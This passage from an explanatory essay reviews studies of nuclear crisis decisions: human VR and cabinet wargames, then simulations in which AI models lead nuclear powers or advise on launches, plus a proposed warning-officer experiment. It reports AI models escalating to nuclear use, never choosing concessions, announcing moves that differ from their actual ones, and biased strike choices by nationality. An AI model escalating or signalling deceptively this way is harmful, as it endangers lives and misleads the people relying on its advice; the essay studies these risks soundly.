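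Petrov's superiors would have faced a different decision, about how to respond to an attack that someone else had reported. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of that decision called The Nuclear Biscuit. Participants play an American president who learns that missiles are on their way and has about 15 minutes to respond. According to Princeton University, Weiner and Kütt collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

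In the simulation, military advisers offer the president three options, and at the end an aide displays the launch codes. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian report, Kütt said that the great majority of participants chose one of the three options and very few chose not to respond. Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. In their summary for a Princeton University seminar, they concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally with missiles on the way.

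Most of these participants did not stop a launch, although they had full power to do so. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects a leader's presence to prevent one. But the simulation does not show that they trusted a false warning too easily, because their task was to choose a response, not to judge whether the warning was true. Weiner said they felt they were deciding under uncertainty. Students and policy professionals are also less prepared than a real president might be, although presidents differ in how seriously they take preparatory briefings.

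The list of options may also have influenced them. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that in experiments on nuclear decisions, many people choose "no launch" if it is listed, and most choose some form of retaliation if it is not. According to Podvig, waiting was the normal next step in the 1983 Soviet procedure, since even the preliminary command did not launch any missiles. If people tend to choose from the options they are given, that procedure probably protected the Soviet Union more than the character of whoever was on the conference call did.

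Weiner thinks governments should plan around such limits. Scientific American quotes her as saying that in a crisis people forget what they had told themselves to remember. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) makes a similar case, calling bias critical but under-addressed. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI systems could make human blind spots worse by speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information. The virtual-reality study supports their worry about people under pressure, but it did not test their claim about AI because it did not include an AI adviser.

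### Cabinets in a wargame

Real leaders usually have advisers who can disagree with each other, and Jacquelyn Schneider's wargames include them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games with 580 players. *Wargaming War Games*, an earlier account of the design, explains that each team of four to six played a national security cabinet in a crisis. Each team was randomly assigned to one of four versions. Three included weaknesses in nuclear command systems or ways to exploit them, and the fourth, the control, included neither.

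The players were more varied than those in most experiments. According to the Hoover Institution, by March 2020 Schneider had run about a hundred games with people from around the world, including business and technology executives.

Cold War theorists had feared that a state with a vulnerable command system would fire before it lost the ability to. Schneider and colleagues found no immediate incentive to do so. They saw more danger in teams that were overconfident about their own cyber weapons and so attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with vulnerable command systems also tended somewhat to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

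Given that tendency, a government that feared for its command system might weaken the rule that people must decide, even if it had no enthusiasm for AI. The same fear led Soviet planners to discuss an automatic Dead Hand. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) still describes the theories in this field as full of contradictions, and a study of 580 players in one fictional crisis cannot settle them. The game is also a poor guide to 1983, because its versions differed in how secure the command system was, not in whether a warning was true.

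### AI models as national leaders

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a simulation study with AI models in place of the human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

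Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear exchange.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

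All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

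GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Testing it only without deadlines would have given a misleading picture of how it behaved under time pressure.

The results are sobering, as Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, an article for general readers, but the rules of the game explain some of them. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Escalating further than the opponent was therefore a good way to win, and the models had no voters, casualties or memories of Hiroshima to weigh against it. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give precise rates.

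The accident rule is the part of the game most like the 1983 false alert. The player whose move had changed knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move. However, the escalation in the game had really happened and only the intention behind it was in doubt, while in 1983 no missiles had been launched.

One of Gemini's defeats illustrates the opposite danger, a missed attack. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. All-out war followed that turn. Repeated false alarms could similarly lead a warning crew to dismiss a real attack.

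Payne also found that nuclear threats seldom worked, with opponents backing down after only 25 per cent of the nuclear-level moves for which he could see a response. He cites a 2025 survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans then have less control. If governments believe this too, they have a reason to automate that is unrelated to accuracy.

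AI models had already escalated crises in earlier simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran invented countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were more common. Also in 2024, Lamparth, Schneider and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. That game had no nuclear options, but its comparison with experts is valuable because most later studies lack one.

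### The same model in different tests

Two papers from August 2026 tested newer models and found very different rates of nuclear use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on one decision, the last move of a board game between two countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Launching them always won the game, and the other side could not retaliate. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

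He varied whether the model's side was losing, level or far ahead, and ran each combination 30 times. With English prompts, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched every time, even when they were certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 per cent of runs when losing, 93 per cent when level and 40 per cent when far ahead.

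Language made a large difference for some models. When Touchent gave Sonnet the same problem in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93 to 17 per cent in the level game and from 40 per cent to zero when it was ahead. He then kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. From a winning position, it launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and human lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries associations that English writing lacks, though he cannot inspect the training data to check.

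Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models a far less dramatic task. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In these, the model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The team is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, which announced the benchmark on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

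Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that AI advisers that suggest threats this often could help make them seem normal.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests.

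| Study | GPT-5.2's task | What the rules rewarded | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country against another AI over many turns | Escalating further than the opponent | 64 per cent of its games |
| Touchent, English prompts | Choose the last move of a board game | Launching, which always won | 100 per cent of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five courses of action for a state | Nothing | Under 2 per cent of answers |

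The model was the same, so the tests must explain most of the difference. None of these rates measures the chance that GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear war. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between AI players leading two nuclear-armed states. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argues that researchers do not yet know what causes such escalation and should find out.

The models also gave varying answers to the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next is hard to correct, and an officer who saw only one answer would not know that it might have been different.

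The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country named. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this could reflect real differences in doctrine. In a sample of the answers given on China's behalf, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

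*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post, found a similar effect in an informal test of more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians, to save 1,000 civilians on its own side. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5, another model from the same company, did not show this pattern. The samples were small and the strike was not nuclear, but the results suggest that newer models do not necessarily judge more evenly.

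These studies are further evidence against Putin's claim about "any algorithm". AI models ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to always using them, depending on the model, the language and the rules. But the studies do not show what a model would have done in Petrov's place, because none of the models had to judge whether a warning was true. They played or advised national leaders, a position that, as Singer objected, no AI holds. Jensen and colleagues' models also could not ask for more information, which a sensible warning officer would want first.

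### An experiment closer to 1983

The aircraft studies are the closest to Petrov's task because participants had to decide whether to believe a machine that might be wrong. A closer test would give people who know a warning system well about ten minutes to judge an alert that might be false.

The participants should be serving or retired warning officers, or trainees who had worked with a mock system long enough to know how it usually behaved. Each would sit through many uneventful shifts before a single alert, because anyone who had already faced one would expect another. The researchers would decide at random whether the alert was real or false, whether it showed five missiles or several hundred, and whether conventional software or an AI model had produced it. The officer would then report an attack, a false alert or uncertainty. Ground radar data would arrive in time to help in only some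 sessions.

The researchers would have to count missed attacks as well as wrongly confirmed false alerts. Psychologists separate a general reluctance to confirm anything from real skill with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the share of real attacks that officers confirm and F the share of false alerts that they wrongly confirm, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one crew confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of false ones. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. Another crew confirms only 50 per cent of real attacks and 2 per cent of false ones, for a d′ of 2.05. The second crew rejects 98 per cent of false alerts and would look like a room full of Petrovs, but it is no better at telling a real attack from a false one.

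An AI model should receive the same data, first alone and then as an adviser to some of the officers. This would test the argument that a person and a machine are safer together because they fail for different reasons. If officers with an AI had a higher d′ than officers alone and the AI alone, the argument would hold for that system. If the officers just repeated the AI's errors, having a human in the loop would add very little.

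In a second stage, teams like Schneider's could receive the officers' reports under the time limit that Weiner and Kütt used. Some teams would receive the computer's alarm before the officer's opinion, as Podvig thinks happened in 1983, and others would receive the opinion first. Comparing the two groups would show whether a telephone call like Petrov's still changes minds after the alarm has arrived.

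The experiment would need a lot of officers. To detect a difference between a group that rejects 60 per cent of false alerts and one that rejects 80 per cent, with the usual standards of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78 people.

Two kinds of alert, two sizes of attack and two kinds of software make eight groups. If the researchers want to compare any one group with another, they would need more than 600 officers in total. Few countries could spare that many, so the researchers would probably have to use cadets for much of the experiment.

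Even this design could not reproduce what Petrov believed, because officers in an exercise know that no missiles are coming. They may also expect an attack, since exercises usually contain one. The researchers could remove that expectation only by putting false data on live screens without telling the crew, which is close to what happened by accident at NORAD in November 1979.
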